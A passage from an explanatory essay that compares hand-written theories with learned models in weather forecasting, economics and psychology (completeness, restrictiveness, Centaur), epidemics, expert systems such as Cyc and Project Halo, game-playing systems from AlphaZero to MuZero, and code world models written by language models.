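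Learned models can also inherit errors from the reconstructions they are trained on. Tropical cyclones are too weak in ERA5, and Beucler and colleagues link this to the same fault in models trained on it. They also consider the reconstructions part of the reason that small changes in the starting state may not grow in learned models as they do in the real atmosphere.

A learned model can still surpass the physics model behind its training data. The physics model fills in what nobody measured, but observations repeatedly correct the reconstruction toward the real weather. A network that learns to predict each corrected state from the previous one therefore doesn't have to reproduce the physics model's drift. That may be why NeuralGCM and ACE2 avoid much of the excessive warming above the tropics.

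The first version of ECMWF's learned ensemble produced traces of rain in deserts. In the second, ECMWF wrote in simple hard limits, for example that rainfall can't be negative, which reduced the false rain and made the forecasts more physically consistent.

Systems trained directly on observations would remove most of the hidden physics. They take in satellite, balloon and station measurements instead of a reconstructed atmosphere, and predict future measurements or local weather. ECMWF has shown that its version can produce medium-range forecasts, and Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026), in *AI-DOP*, describe the approach as a rapidly evolving line of research. ECMWF's operational AIFS still starts from the physics model's estimate of the current weather. According to Beucler and colleagues, even the observation-based systems rely on some hand-written physics, because some of the observational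 products they use already contain physical modelling. For instance, a satellite measures radiation, and converting that to a temperature requires a physical model.

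## How much of human behaviour hand-written theories capture

Economists and psychologists have no equations for human behaviour as well established as those for the motion of air. When one of their theories predicts badly, the theory may be wrong, or the behaviour may be hard to predict, since two people often value the same gamble differently. To find out which, researchers can compare the theory with a flexible model trained on the same data and work out what share of the predictable behaviour the theory captures.

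### Completeness

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, call this share the theory's completeness:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{baseline}} - E_{\text{theory}}}{E_{\text{baseline}} - E_{\text{best}}}$$

$E_{\text{baseline}}$ is the error of a naive rule, such as guessing at random, and $E_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest error that any rule with the same inputs could reach. A theory scores 0 if it does no better than the naive rule and 1 if it captures everything predictable. If the theory has few constants and plenty of data to fit them, the gap between its score and 1 is almost entirely structural error.

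In the first test, 179 Swiss students valued 50 lotteries, each with two possible prizes or losses. For each lottery, they gave the guaranteed payment they considered just as good. Because so many people valued the same lotteries, a lookup table gives an easy estimate of the best achievable error. For each lottery, it predicts the average answer in the training data. The naive rule predicts the lottery's expected value, so it values a 50% chance of 100 dollars at 50 dollars.

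An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), gives these results for lotteries and two other tasks:

| Task | Theory | Baseline error | Theory's error | Best error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuing lotteries | Expected utility | 103.81 | 99.67 | 65.58 | 11% |
| Valuing lotteries | Cumulative prospect theory | 103.81 | 67.38 | 65.58 | 95% |
| First move in a game | Cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
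| First move, easier games | Cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
| Imitating coin flips | Avoidance of streaks | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

For prospect theory, the calculation is $(103.81 - 67.38)/(103.81 - 65.58) = 36.43/38.23$, or 95%. Expected utility theory assumes that people weigh the subjective value of each prize by its true probability. Cumulative prospect theory lets them distort the probability $p$ as well:

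$$w(p) = \frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}}$$

With the constants fitted to these data ($\delta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.525$), a 5% chance counts as about 10% and a 95% chance counts as only about 70%. This one hand-written curve accounts for most of the difference between the two theories.

In the games, two players each choose one of three actions at the same time, without any practice. Cognitive hierarchy theory assumes that some players choose at random, others choose the best reply to random play, and more sophisticated ones reply to a mixture of the simpler types. Its completeness ranges from 67% to 97% depending on which games the researchers include. The theory does best when one action is much better than the others against random play.

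In the last task, people tried to imitate eight flips of a fair coin, and the theory had to predict the eighth flip from the first seven. The lowest possible error is only slightly below that of pure guessing. The theory achieves 14% of that possible reduction in error, while a table that uses only the number of heads in the first seven flips achieves 59%.

### How the benchmark depends on the inputs

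The lookup table for lotteries contains only prizes and probabilities, and nothing about the person answering. In another test, Fudenberg and colleagues sorted people into three groups according to their answers to five of the lotteries, then predicted the other lotteries for each group separately. The lookup table's error fell from about 66 to 55. Prospect theory, fitted to each group, reached 57, which is lower than the supposedly best achievable error for everyone together. (The two tests used somewhat different people and lotteries, so the comparison is approximate.)

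Prospect theory's completeness of 95% means that a better formula with the same inputs could hardly improve the predictions. It doesn't mean that the theory explains 95% of how people value risk. To predict much better, a modeller would have to record something new, such as people's age or how the experimenter worded the lottery.

The lookup table also needs many observations of each situation. With only 30% of the coin-flip data, its error was 0.2479 instead of 0.2441, so a theory with an error of 0.2492 would appear 38% complete instead of 14%. A weak benchmark makes a theory look more complete than it is. This matters outside the laboratory, where the same situation rarely occurs twice and researchers have to use a machine-learning model instead of the table.

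*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) reviews such comparisons. Existing theories are nearly complete for predicting how people value simple lotteries and the average rate of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They fall far short for lotteries with unknown probabilities and for several kinds of games. Liang considers it an open question what distinguishes the two groups.

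### Restrictiveness

A theory can also be nearly complete because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, test for this by fitting theories to invented behaviour. They generate random answers to the lotteries, subject to two conditions. Each answer must lie between the two prizes, and a lottery that is better in every respect must get a higher value. They then fit the theory to each set of answers and compute its restrictiveness:

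$$r = \frac{\text{theory's average error on invented behaviour}}{\text{baseline's average error on invented behaviour}}$$

A theory that can fit any behaviour scores 0, and one that fits invented behaviour no better than the baseline scores 1. Only a theory with a high score gets much credit for fitting real people's behaviour.

Prospect theory has a restrictiveness score of 0.28 on two-prize lotteries, which means it would have fitted many imaginary populations quite well. This makes its 95% completeness weaker evidence for the theory than it first seems. Disappointment aversion, a theory in which people especially dislike outcomes below what they consider the gamble to be worth, scores 0.47 but is only 27% complete. It rules out more behaviour, including much of what people actually do. Prospect theory is more restrictive when lotteries have more outcomes, scoring 0.83 for six, so a good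 fit to those lotteries would be much stronger evidence for it.

One theory of how people play games assumes that they choose an action more often the better it does against random play. With a single fitted constant, it reached a completeness of 73% and a restrictiveness of 0.97. It explains less than prospect theory does for lotteries, but its success is harder to attribute to flexibility.

A detailed model of a mechanism can predict worse than a crude summary. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang also tried to predict how many households in each of 43 Indian villages would take up microfinance after local leaders heard about it. A model with four constants that traced how the news spread through each village's social network was 7% complete. A regression on one number, how central the leaders were in the network, was 26% complete and also more restrictive. These percentages are imprecise because there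 were so few villages.

All these scores are for theories whose constants were fitted to the data. In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Einsiedler (2026) instead draws the constants from the range of values in earlier studies, so the whole theory is fixed in advance. Prospect theory then keeps 66% of the completeness it has when fitted, expected utility 85%, and disappointment aversion 3%. The formulas alone exclude little conceivable behaviour, and the usual values of the constants exclude most of what the formulas allow. Einsiedler scores each draw separately, which penalises uncertainty about the constants. Averaging the predictions of many draws would give a squared error no larger than the average of their separate squared errors, and usually a smaller one.

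### Nearly ten thousand choices between gambles

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected people's choices between 9,831 pairs of gambles. The largest dataset from other researchers had fewer than 300 pairs. The 9,831 pairs are part of a collection of over 13,000 problems and 240,000 judgements that some of the same researchers described in 2019.

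They put theories into neural networks one assumption at a time. In expected utility theory, the value of gamble $A$ is

$$V(A) = \sum_i u(x_i)\,p_i$$

where $x_i$ is a payoff, $p_i$ its probability and $u$ the subjective value of money. Theorists normally write a formula for $u$. Peterson and colleagues kept the sum but let a network learn $u$ from the data. For prospect theory, a network also learned how people distort $p_i$. At the other extreme, an unconstrained network received both gambles and could combine their contents in any way.

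| Model | Problems in which it predicted the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, learned $u$ | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory, learned $u$ and distortion | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.2% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.8% |

The learned versions of both theories beat every hand-written formula for the same functions, using a fifth to a quarter of the data. None of 21 other well-known theories beat prospect theory. But hand-written theories did better when there were only as few problems as in earlier experiments. The best of them was BEAST, which combines expected value with four kinds of mental simulation. The unconstrained network overtook it as data accumulated. Peterson and colleagues suggest that theories of choice may have stayed simple because there was too little data to support complicated ones, as the trade-off between structural and estimation error would predict.

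The largest improvement came from dropping the assumption that people value each gamble separately. How much someone values a gamble apparently depends on what else is on offer. Peterson and colleagues used this to build the mixture of theories, a model with two learned value functions and two learned distortions of probability, in which networks set the mix based on both gambles. When one gamble is better in every outcome, the model instead uses a fixed probability that people choose the better one. The model needed less data than the unconstrained network and predicted about as well, and a person can still read its parts.

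The older theories' measured completeness depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a coin flip, which is right half the time, and the unconstrained network is the best achievable model, the learned version of prospect theory achieves 32.3 of the 34.8 percentage points of possible improvement, making it 93% complete. If the baseline were a simple rule that was right 75% of the time, it would be only 75% complete. Peterson and colleagues mainly scored predictions of the share of people choosing each gamble, which is harder than predicting the majority choice. Liang counts this among the problems where existing theories fall far short.

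Several groups have used a network in this way to find what a theory lacks. Liang describes a repeated game in which a standard learning theory was only about 30% complete. The network's most useful inputs showed that players sorted their actions into two classes and avoided repeating themselves within each class. When the researchers added this to the theory, it matched the best network.

### New people and new gambles

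A theory that is nearly complete for one task may fail on the next, where a slightly less complete theory may do better. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, tested this with valuations of two-prize lotteries from 44 groups of people. When they trained and tested within one group, two machine-learning methods beat both expected utility and prospect theory in 38 of the 44 groups. But prospect theory's error was on average only 6% higher than that of a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

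They then fitted each model to one group, tested it on another, and divided its error by the lowest error that any of the methods could reach when fitted directly to the new group. In the most favourable 5% of cases, this ratio was at most 1.02 for both prospect theory and the random forest. In the least favourable 5%, it was at least 2.62 for prospect theory and 6.42 for the random forest.

When two groups of people had valued the same lotteries, all the methods transferred about equally well from one group to the other. The random forest failed when the lotteries changed. It predicts averages of the answers in its training data, so a forest trained on prizes of up to 100 dollars can't predict a value of 400 for a lottery with a prize of 1,000. Prospect theory has a formula that still applies to the larger prize. But each model here was trained on a single group, which had usually valued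 a limited set of lotteries, and a network trained on thousands of varied gambles might transfer much better.

Theories can also fail outside the situations that inspired them. Liang describes a simple theory of first moves that had predicted play in earlier laboratory games very well. Researchers trained an algorithm to design games where the theory would fail, and people's choices in those games departed from its predictions. Their choices still followed consistent patterns, so the theory had left out something that didn't show up in the earlier games.

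### Centaur

Centaur is the most ambitious attempt to cover many tasks with one learned model. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) took Meta's language model Llama 3.1, with 70 billion constants, and trained it further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, covering more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. In the version published in *Nature* in 2025, Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than specialised hand-written models in all but one experiment. Its negative log-likelihood per choice averaged 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the hand-written models. These averages correspond to typical probabilities of 64% and 57% for the choice the person made.

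Centaur also predicted behaviour in experiments with a new cover story, a changed structure or an unfamiliar kind of problem. This is better evidence of transfer than a high score on new participants in old experiments. However, Centaur's advantage doesn't come only from the 160 experiments, because it is built on Llama, which was trained on a huge amount of text that presumably includes many descriptions of how people behave.

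Critics mostly accept that Centaur predicts well but dispute that it works like a human mind. In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Bowers and colleagues reported that Centaur could recall as many as 256 digits in a memory test, whereas people typically recall about seven. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Namazova and colleagues let Centaur make its own choices instead of predicting a real participant's next choice, and its behaviour systematically diverged from people's. This divergence matters for a world model because it has to run on its own output, whereas Centaur's predictions of a real participant each start from a correct record of what that person has done so far.

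In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Liu and Ding removed the task instructions or replaced them with misleading ones. Centaur's predictions got worse but still beat those of the hand-written models in some tasks, so it must have been relying partly on patterns in the sequence of answers, such as a habit of repeating the last choice. Such habits are real features of behaviour, and it is legitimate to use them for prediction, but success that relies on them is weaker evidence that Centaur understood the task. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical concerns about Centaur, including its status as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition.

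Binz and colleagues also proposed a use for Centaur that doesn't require it to resemble a mind. They asked another language model to suggest how people choose between two products rated by several experts, and turned the suggestion into a formal model. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the formal model didn't, and used them to revise the model. The revised model predicted about as well as Centaur, and people can read it. Language models can thus help write scientific theories, and comparing a theory with a learned model can show where it still falls short.

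### Epidemics

Epidemic models place human behaviour inside a physical process. In the simplest kind, the number of infected people $I$ changes according to

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{S I}{N} - g I$$

where $S$ is the number of people who can still catch the disease, $N$ is the population, $g$ is the rate of recovery and $\beta$ is the rate at which contacts spread infection. The accounting is as safe as conservation of water, since every new infection moves one person from $S$ to $I$. But $\beta$ depends on how often people meet, whether they wear masks and how they react to the news.

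Small changes in $\beta$ can change a forecast greatly. Suppose each case leads to new ones after five days. If each infected person infects 1.2 others, weekly cases grow to 2.8 times their starting level in four weeks. If each infects 0.8 others, weekly cases fall to 0.29 times that level. The same equation therefore gives two forecasts that differ by a factor of almost ten.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from dozens of teams. Some used mechanistic models like the one above, usually with more categories of people, and others used statistical models or neural networks. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer et al., 2022) compared 27 models that had forecast deaths regularly. About two thirds of them, including models of both kinds, beat a baseline that carried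 the latest weekly count forward. The most consistently accurate forecast was an ensemble that combined the teams' predictions, much as NOAA's pool combines two kinds of weather model. Errors twenty weeks ahead were three to five times as large as errors one week ahead.

Forecasts of new COVID-19 cases were less reliable than forecasts of deaths. *Challenges of COVID-19 case forecasting in the United States, 2020–2021* (Lopez et al., 2024) found that ensembles again did best, and that forecasts were worst when cases were changing quickly. In the growth phases of three major waves, intervals that should have contained the true number 95% of the time contained it less than half the time. Deaths are probably easier to forecast because they follow infections by several weeks, so much of what determines them has already happened. New cases depend more directly on how people will behave next.

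These evaluations can't show whether mechanistic or statistical models are better in general. The teams used different data and revised their models during the pandemic, so no comparison isolates the effect of the hand-written equations. Nobody can compute a lookup table's error for an epidemic either, because each week of a pandemic happens only once.

Modellers can also use mechanistic models to estimate the effects of a policy, a use that forecast scores don't measure. To estimate for a health department what would happen if schools closed, a modeller can lower $\beta$ and use the equation to calculate the consequences of the assumed behaviour, but a person still has to judge how far contacts would fall. A modeller who needs a guarantee instead of a forecast can use a range of possible values for $\beta$.

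## Large hand-built systems and what became of them

The hand-written theories compared so far are small. Prospect theory has a few fitted constants, and even the CaRT+ river model has only 14 state variables. A general model of everyday life would need millions of statements, which people would have to write, keep consistent and update as the world changed. Short experiments can't measure how much work that takes, but a few projects have attempted it for years.

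### Expert systems

An expert system applies if-then rules collected from human specialists. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. In 1979, eight outside specialists judged recommendations for ten meningitis patients without knowing which came from the program. They accepted 65% of MYCIN's recommendations, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five Stanford faculty members. Ten patients is a small sample, but in this narrow field the rules seem to have worked about as well as the faculty members' judgment.

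Digital Equipment Corporation had to keep revising the hand-written rules in XCON, the system it used to work out which parts a customer's computer order needed. XCON reportedly saved the company $40 million a year. By 1987 it had about 6,200 rules, and staff were changing roughly half of them every year. The company kept releasing new products, which could make existing rules wrong. A learned model would also have needed new data, but nobody would have had to find and rewrite each affected rule.

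### How Cyc represented common sense

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat thought that expert systems failed outside their specialities because they lacked common sense. If someone described a rusty car to a medical program, it might diagnose measles from the reddish spots. In 1984 Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down the knowledge that encyclopedias leave out because everyone already has it. One early test was a pair of sentences: "Napoleon died in 1821. Wellington was greatly saddened." To understand them, a program needs to represent death, war and the fact that people sometimes mourn their enemies.

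Cyc stores this knowledge as assertions in formal logic. In simplified notation, two of them might be:

```
isa(Socrates, Human)
implies(isa(X, Human), mortal(X))
```

From the assertions that Socrates is a man and that all men are mortal, Cyc's inference engine derives that Socrates is mortal. Many assertions hold only by default, so the rule that birds fly can stay when someone adds that penguins don't. Each assertion also belongs to a context, called a microtheory. "Socrates is alive" is true in the context of 430 BC and false in the context of 1995. A context can inherit assertions from broader ones. Two contexts can contradict each other, so Cyc's developers never had to make the whole system consistent.

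Cyc's developers had to decide which context each assertion belonged in. By 2010 Cyc had more than 20,000 contexts, some of them 50 levels down in the hierarchy, and choosing the right one could take a trained person several minutes. Reasoning also slowed as the system grew. The developers wrote more than 1,000 specialised inference engines to speed it up, and in 2010 they switched off the most general engine because Cyc ran faster without it.

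Missing assertions could produce false predictions about the effects of actions. Cyc once derived that a bronze statue would still be a statue after someone melted it into slag. Its knowledge base included the rule that bronze remains bronze when it melts, but nobody had thought to add that a statue has to keep its shape.

### Forty years of writing assertions

Lenat expected the manual work to be temporary. Once Cyc contained enough common sense, it would learn by reading and eventually by running its own experiments. He repeatedly moved the date:

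| Year | Assertions | Lenat's expectation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 1 million | Enough knowledge to learn by reading by 1995 |
| 1995 | 1 million, re-entered in a new language | Learning by reading within ten years |
| 2001 | 1.5 million | 100 million assertions by 2007 |
| 2015 | 15 million | 95% of the way to learning by itself |
| 2022 | about 30 million | – |

Liu's 2025 history, *Cyc*, puts the total cost at $200 million and 2,000 person-years. The number of assertions doubled about every six years. Liu also estimates that the cost of each new assertion fell from about $5 before 2010 to $0.70 after 2015. These figures are rough, since even at $5 each, 30 million assertions would have cost only $150 million, less than the stated total. The falling cost might mean that existing knowledge made new knowledge easier to add, as Lenat had predicted. But many of the later assertions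 probably came from clients' business rules, which are easier to formalise than common sense because they are already written down.

### The arguments over Cyc

Lenat's case for Cyc grew out of AM, a program he built in 1976 that started with 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 rules of thumb. It rediscovered prime numbers, then ran out of interesting things to find. Lenat concluded that a program can learn only things close to what it already contains, so people have to supply a large body of knowledge first. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agrees that AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge about the world, but that doesn't settle how to encode it.

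Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, make a different argument, which doesn't depend on Cyc learning by itself. They propose combining Cyc with a language model, because a language model's answers are plausible but not necessarily correct, whereas Cyc can show every step of its reasoning and the source of each piece of knowledge.

The best evidence that Cyc's common sense was reusable comes from the Cleveland Clinic, where Cyc turned researchers' questions about heart patients into database queries. Lenat said the project needed about 120,000 new assertions, or 0.5% of the total, and that 95% of the assertions used to answer questions were already in Cyc. Other clients included the CIA and Goldman Sachs, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*. In the same article, Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years, credits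 Cyc with ideas about representing context and reasoning at scale that later spread widely.

Outsiders could check very little of this. Cycorp, Cyc's developer, released a public subset called OpenCyc in 2001 but withdrew it in 2017. A larger version for researchers closed around 2019. In 2015 Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, both sympathetic to Cyc's approach, complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of it. Some former employees have said online that much of what clients saw was code written for each project. Liu repeats these accounts but treats them as unverified. If they are right, successful applications are weaker evidence for the value of Cyc's common sense than they seem.

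Liu concludes that Cyc failed, and by Lenat's original standard it clearly did, since people were still checking each new assertion by hand in 2023. Language models have learned to interpret ordinary English without a hand-written base of common sense, which Lenat had thought impossible. Their success doesn't refute his argument for reasoning that people can audit. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) describes a comprehensive knowledge resource like Cyc as a continuing goal in the field.

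### Project Halo's science exams

Project Halo tested hand-written knowledge much more openly. Vulcan, a company owned by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, paid three teams to encode 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. Vulcan's staff then ran the finished systems on new questions in the style of the Advanced Placement exam, which American students take for college credit. During the test, the teams only translated the questions into formal logic. *Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010) reports that the systems got between 30% and 50% right. Xconomy's *Vulcan’s “Digital Aristotle” Moves Toward Vision of Computers that Answer Scientific Questions* puts the cost at about $10,000 a page, or about $700,000 in total.

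One of the three teams came from Cycorp. Its knowledge base was about a hundred times larger than the others', but its system scored slightly lower overall, and the team couldn't show any measurable benefit from the extra knowledge. This is one of the few public comparisons that involved Cyc. It wasn't a clean test of common sense, because Cycorp's system sometimes gave several answers to a multiple-choice question and got no credit, and the best-scoring team had employed professional chemists.

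Most of the cost came from specialists in formal logic, so in its second phase the project built a tool called AURA that let scientists enter knowledge themselves. They drew diagrams of concepts and their relations, and AURA turned these into logic. Experienced authors encoded parts of three textbooks. The chemistry system got 73% right on questions they had seen in advance, but 18% on all the new questions. Its author had tuned it too closely to the known questions, and AURA couldn't represent the step-by-step procedures that some of the new ones required. The biology system got 47% of its new questions right.

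Gunning and colleagues also measured how the biology score changed with the hours spent entering knowledge. These scores are for new questions that the researchers had selected to suit AURA's abilities, so they are higher than those for all new questions:

| Author | Hours of entry | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Newly trained | 120 | 21% |
| Newly trained, after more time | 300 | 60% |
| Experienced | 120 | 60% |
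| Experienced | 600 | 76% |

The experienced author needed five times as many hours to go from 60% to 76%. The biology material filled 44 pages, so 600 hours is about 14 hours a page. At that rate, a 1,200-page textbook would take one person about eight years. That is feasible for a publisher and far cheaper than $10,000 a page, although the estimate excludes the cost of developing AURA.

Teamwork also helped. Three biologists in India together built a system that correctly answered 75% of all the new biology questions, so 47% was not the most a hand-written biology system could achieve. But none of the experienced authors' systems scored above 80%, even on questions known in advance. AURA couldn't read diagrams or reason about quantities described only as rising or falling, and people had to rewrite every question in simplified English. These problems came from limits on what the authors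 could express, so more hours of entry wouldn't have fixed them.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

Cyc's critics often see it as an example of a wider pattern in AI, which Sutton (2019) describes in *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers try to build their own knowledge into AI systems. This always helps at first, and they find it satisfying. Later, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even hold it back. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that uses much more computation, through search or learning.

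Sutton attributes this to the falling cost of computation. If computing power were fixed, researchers could improve a system only by adding knowledge to it, but much more power becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes. Adding knowledge also takes time away from work on general methods and can make a system harder to scale up.

In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Chess programs that relied on deep search overtook those based on human understanding of the game, and the same happened in Go about twenty years later. In computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed methods for detecting edges and other features.

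Sutton's argument that built-in knowledge holds back progress resembles the trade-off between structural and estimation error, but under that trade-off the hand-written part causes a lasting loss of accuracy only when it is wrong or incomplete. His argument is also partly about how researchers spend their time, which comparing finished models can't test.

The chess example also involves two kinds of knowledge: how the pieces move, and human judgments about which positions are good. Sutton's lesson concerns the judgments. A program can search ahead only if it can work out the position after each move. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did this using exact rules, a world model that people had written completely by hand. It also judged positions using thousands of hand-designed features, so search alone doesn't explain its win.

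### AlphaZero and MuZero

DeepMind later tested whether a program needs hand-written rules for judging positions. Its AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting with the rules of each game but no human games or advice about strategy. A neural network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win, and a search used the rules of the game to explore future positions. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, then a leading program with a hand-written method of judging positions, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

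MuZero (2019) replaced the rules in the search with a learned model, which has three parts:

$$s_0 = h(o), \qquad (r_k, s_k) = g(s_{k-1}, a_k), \qquad (p_k, v_k) = f(s_k)$$

The function $h$ turns the observed board $o$ into a list of numbers $s_0$. For each imagined move $a_k$, $g$ predicts the next list $s_k$ and any immediate reward $r_k$. From that list, $f$ predicts the promising moves $p_k$ and the eventual result $v_k$. Training adjusts all three functions together so that their predictions match what happens in play and what the search recommends. The list $s_k$ doesn't have to describe the board, so the model can ignore any detail that doesn't affect the choice of move.

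MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also set a new record on a standard set of 57 Atari video games without being given their rules. In the board games, having the exact rules gave AlphaZero no lasting advantage but didn't limit it either, as theory predicts for a true constraint when data are practically unlimited.

Those data came from a hand-written world model. MuZero played its games in a simulator that applied the rules exactly, listed the legal moves in the current position and returned the result. AlphaZero had played 44 million games to learn chess. A hydrologist with 40 years of daily records for a river has fewer than 15,000 days of data, many of them alike, and can't replay a flood to see what a different dam would have done. Later systems need much less experience. EfficientZero (2021), a successor to MuZero, scored above human testers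 on average across a set of Atari games after about two hours of play on each. But it learned far more slowly than people did on the 12 games that Botos and colleagues used.

The rules of chess also stay the same during training and use, whereas a river's catchment or an economy can change. MuZero therefore shows that a program can learn an accurate enough model of an unknown world if it can try actions there easily and very many times. It provides little evidence about worlds where experience is scarce, mistakes do serious harm or the rules change. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, raises the same issue about Sutton's lesson as a whole by asking which problems are similar enough to those that search and learning have already solved.

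### Human design in learned systems

Brooks replied to Sutton's essay six days later in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that learning had only moved the human knowledge in AI elsewhere, not removed it. Engineers design image-recognition networks so that they treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the picture. People also choose the training data, label the images and work out how to train each network. Brooks thinks an honest comparison should include all this effort, along with the cost of computation and electricity.

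Brooks is right that early successes of deep learning relied on human design, and Sutton concedes that vision networks build in certain symmetries. But some of that design has proved replaceable. In 2020, Google researchers tested vision transformers, which have much less built-in knowledge of images than the older convolutional networks. With about 1.3 million training images, the transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than comparable convolutional networks. With 14 million to 300 million images, they did better. AlphaFold's developers likewise dropped a hand-designed symmetry, and the system still predicted protein structures very well.

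Brooks describes a network that classified a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The network lacked the knowledge, which any driver has, that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. Brooks argues that collecting and labelling enough images to prevent such errors is just another way of building in knowledge. That is true, but labelling differs from writing rules because a person can label a stop sign without being able to explain how they recognise its colour in shade or at sunset.

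Hand-written rules are still the obvious choice where people have defined what counts as correct. In 2024 Stockfish's developers removed the last of its hand-written code for judging positions and relied on neural networks instead, but they kept the hand-written rules of chess. Proof checkers such as Lean, which test every step of a mathematical proof, also use fixed rules of inference. A learned checker that accepted one false proof in a thousand would be of little use, because a program that tried a million false proofs would get about a thousand accepted.

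Physics simulators are less clear-cut than chess, where the hand-written rules are the world the program plays in. Engineers often train robot controllers in simulators with hand-written equations of motion, because a simulated robot can fall over millions of times without breaking. The equations for rigid bodies are very accurate, but those for friction and contact are approximations, so a controller that works in simulation may fail on a real floor.

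### Other explanations for these outcomes

Nobody built a second Cyc with a different design, so it's hard to say why the first one failed. Its developers dropped numerical measures of certainty early on in favor of logic with default assumptions, which may have made it harder to represent things that are usually but not always true. Secrecy kept outside researchers from finding errors or building on the work. Lenat estimated in 2005 that perhaps half of Cycorp's funding supported work that moved Cyc in the direction it needed to go. A project with open data, probabilities and steadier funding might have done better, but people would still have had to write and check millions of statements.

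A related weakness is that Sutton's examples all come from fields where general methods that exploit computation eventually outperformed hand-built knowledge. Most of these fields also had a clear measure of success and plenty of data or an easy way to simulate experience. Weather forecasting fits his argument less well, because hand-written equations led that field for decades and also benefited from faster computers. Learned models have overtaken them on many measures only in the last few years.

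The measurements of labour are more reliable than the explanations of failure. XCON's staff changed half its rules each year, and an AURA author spent about 14 hours on each page of biology. But these figures come from people writing rules by hand and may not apply now that language models can write rules at scale.

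## World models written as code by language models

A language model can write a working simulator of a board game for a few cents. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) used well over a hundred such programs, and all the language-model calls together cost about $2.

Researchers call such a program a code world model. Like any hand-written model, it contains only what its author put in, but here the author is a language model trained on a great deal of text about physics, games and programming. For small worlds, the labour of writing the model is no longer the main obstacle. Whether the programs count as accurate enough depends heavily on how researchers test them.

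### How a language model writes a simulator

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, describe the usual procedure. An agent first plays a few games with random moves and records every state, move and result. A language model reads this record along with the rules in English, then writes a Python program with separate functions for the legal moves, the effect of a move, the end of the game and the score. For tic-tac-toe with players 1 and 2, the function for the effect of a move could be:

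```
def apply_action(state, action):
    board = list(state["board"])
    board[action] = state["player"]
    return {"board": board, "player": 3 - state["player"]}
```

Each recorded move then becomes a test. The computer runs the function on the recorded state and move, and compares the output with what happened next. If they differ, or if the program crashes, the error message goes back to the language model, which rewrites the program. This continues until the program reproduces every recorded move or the budget runs out. Finally, a planner uses the program to simulate many possible continuations and picks the move that leads to the best results. The language model has no part in this last stage, so simulating a move takes very little computation, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

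A program can pass these tests by fitting quirks of the recorded data, so some systems accept a repair only if it also improves predictions on transitions withheld from the language model. Others let the agent collect more informative data. In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024), the program must fit past experience and also imply that some plan will earn a reward. The agent tries the plan, and a failure shows where the program is wrong. On grid worlds and planning tasks, WorldCoder needed less experience than deep reinforcement learning and less computation than agents that call a language model at every step.

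Lehrach and colleagues tested their method on ten games. They invented four of them, so the language model couldn't have known the rules beforehand. In nine of the ten games, planning with the generated program did at least as well as having Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro choose moves directly. Part of that advantage comes from the planner, which looks many moves ahead, so the result doesn't measure how accurate the programs were.

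Five of the games hide information, such as the other player's cards. For these, the language model also writes a function that proposes hidden cards consistent with what a player has seen. In the hardest version, the cards stay hidden even in the training record, so the tests can check only whether the proposed cards would have produced the player's observations, not how likely those cards are.

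### Worlds with chance in them

A program that predicts a single next state can't describe how many customers will visit a shop. PoE-World, which Piriyakulkij and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines many small programs that each describe one regularity. It learns a weight $w_i$ for each from data and multiplies their predictions:

$$p(s' \mid s, a) \propto \prod_i p_i(s' \mid s, a)^{w_i}$$

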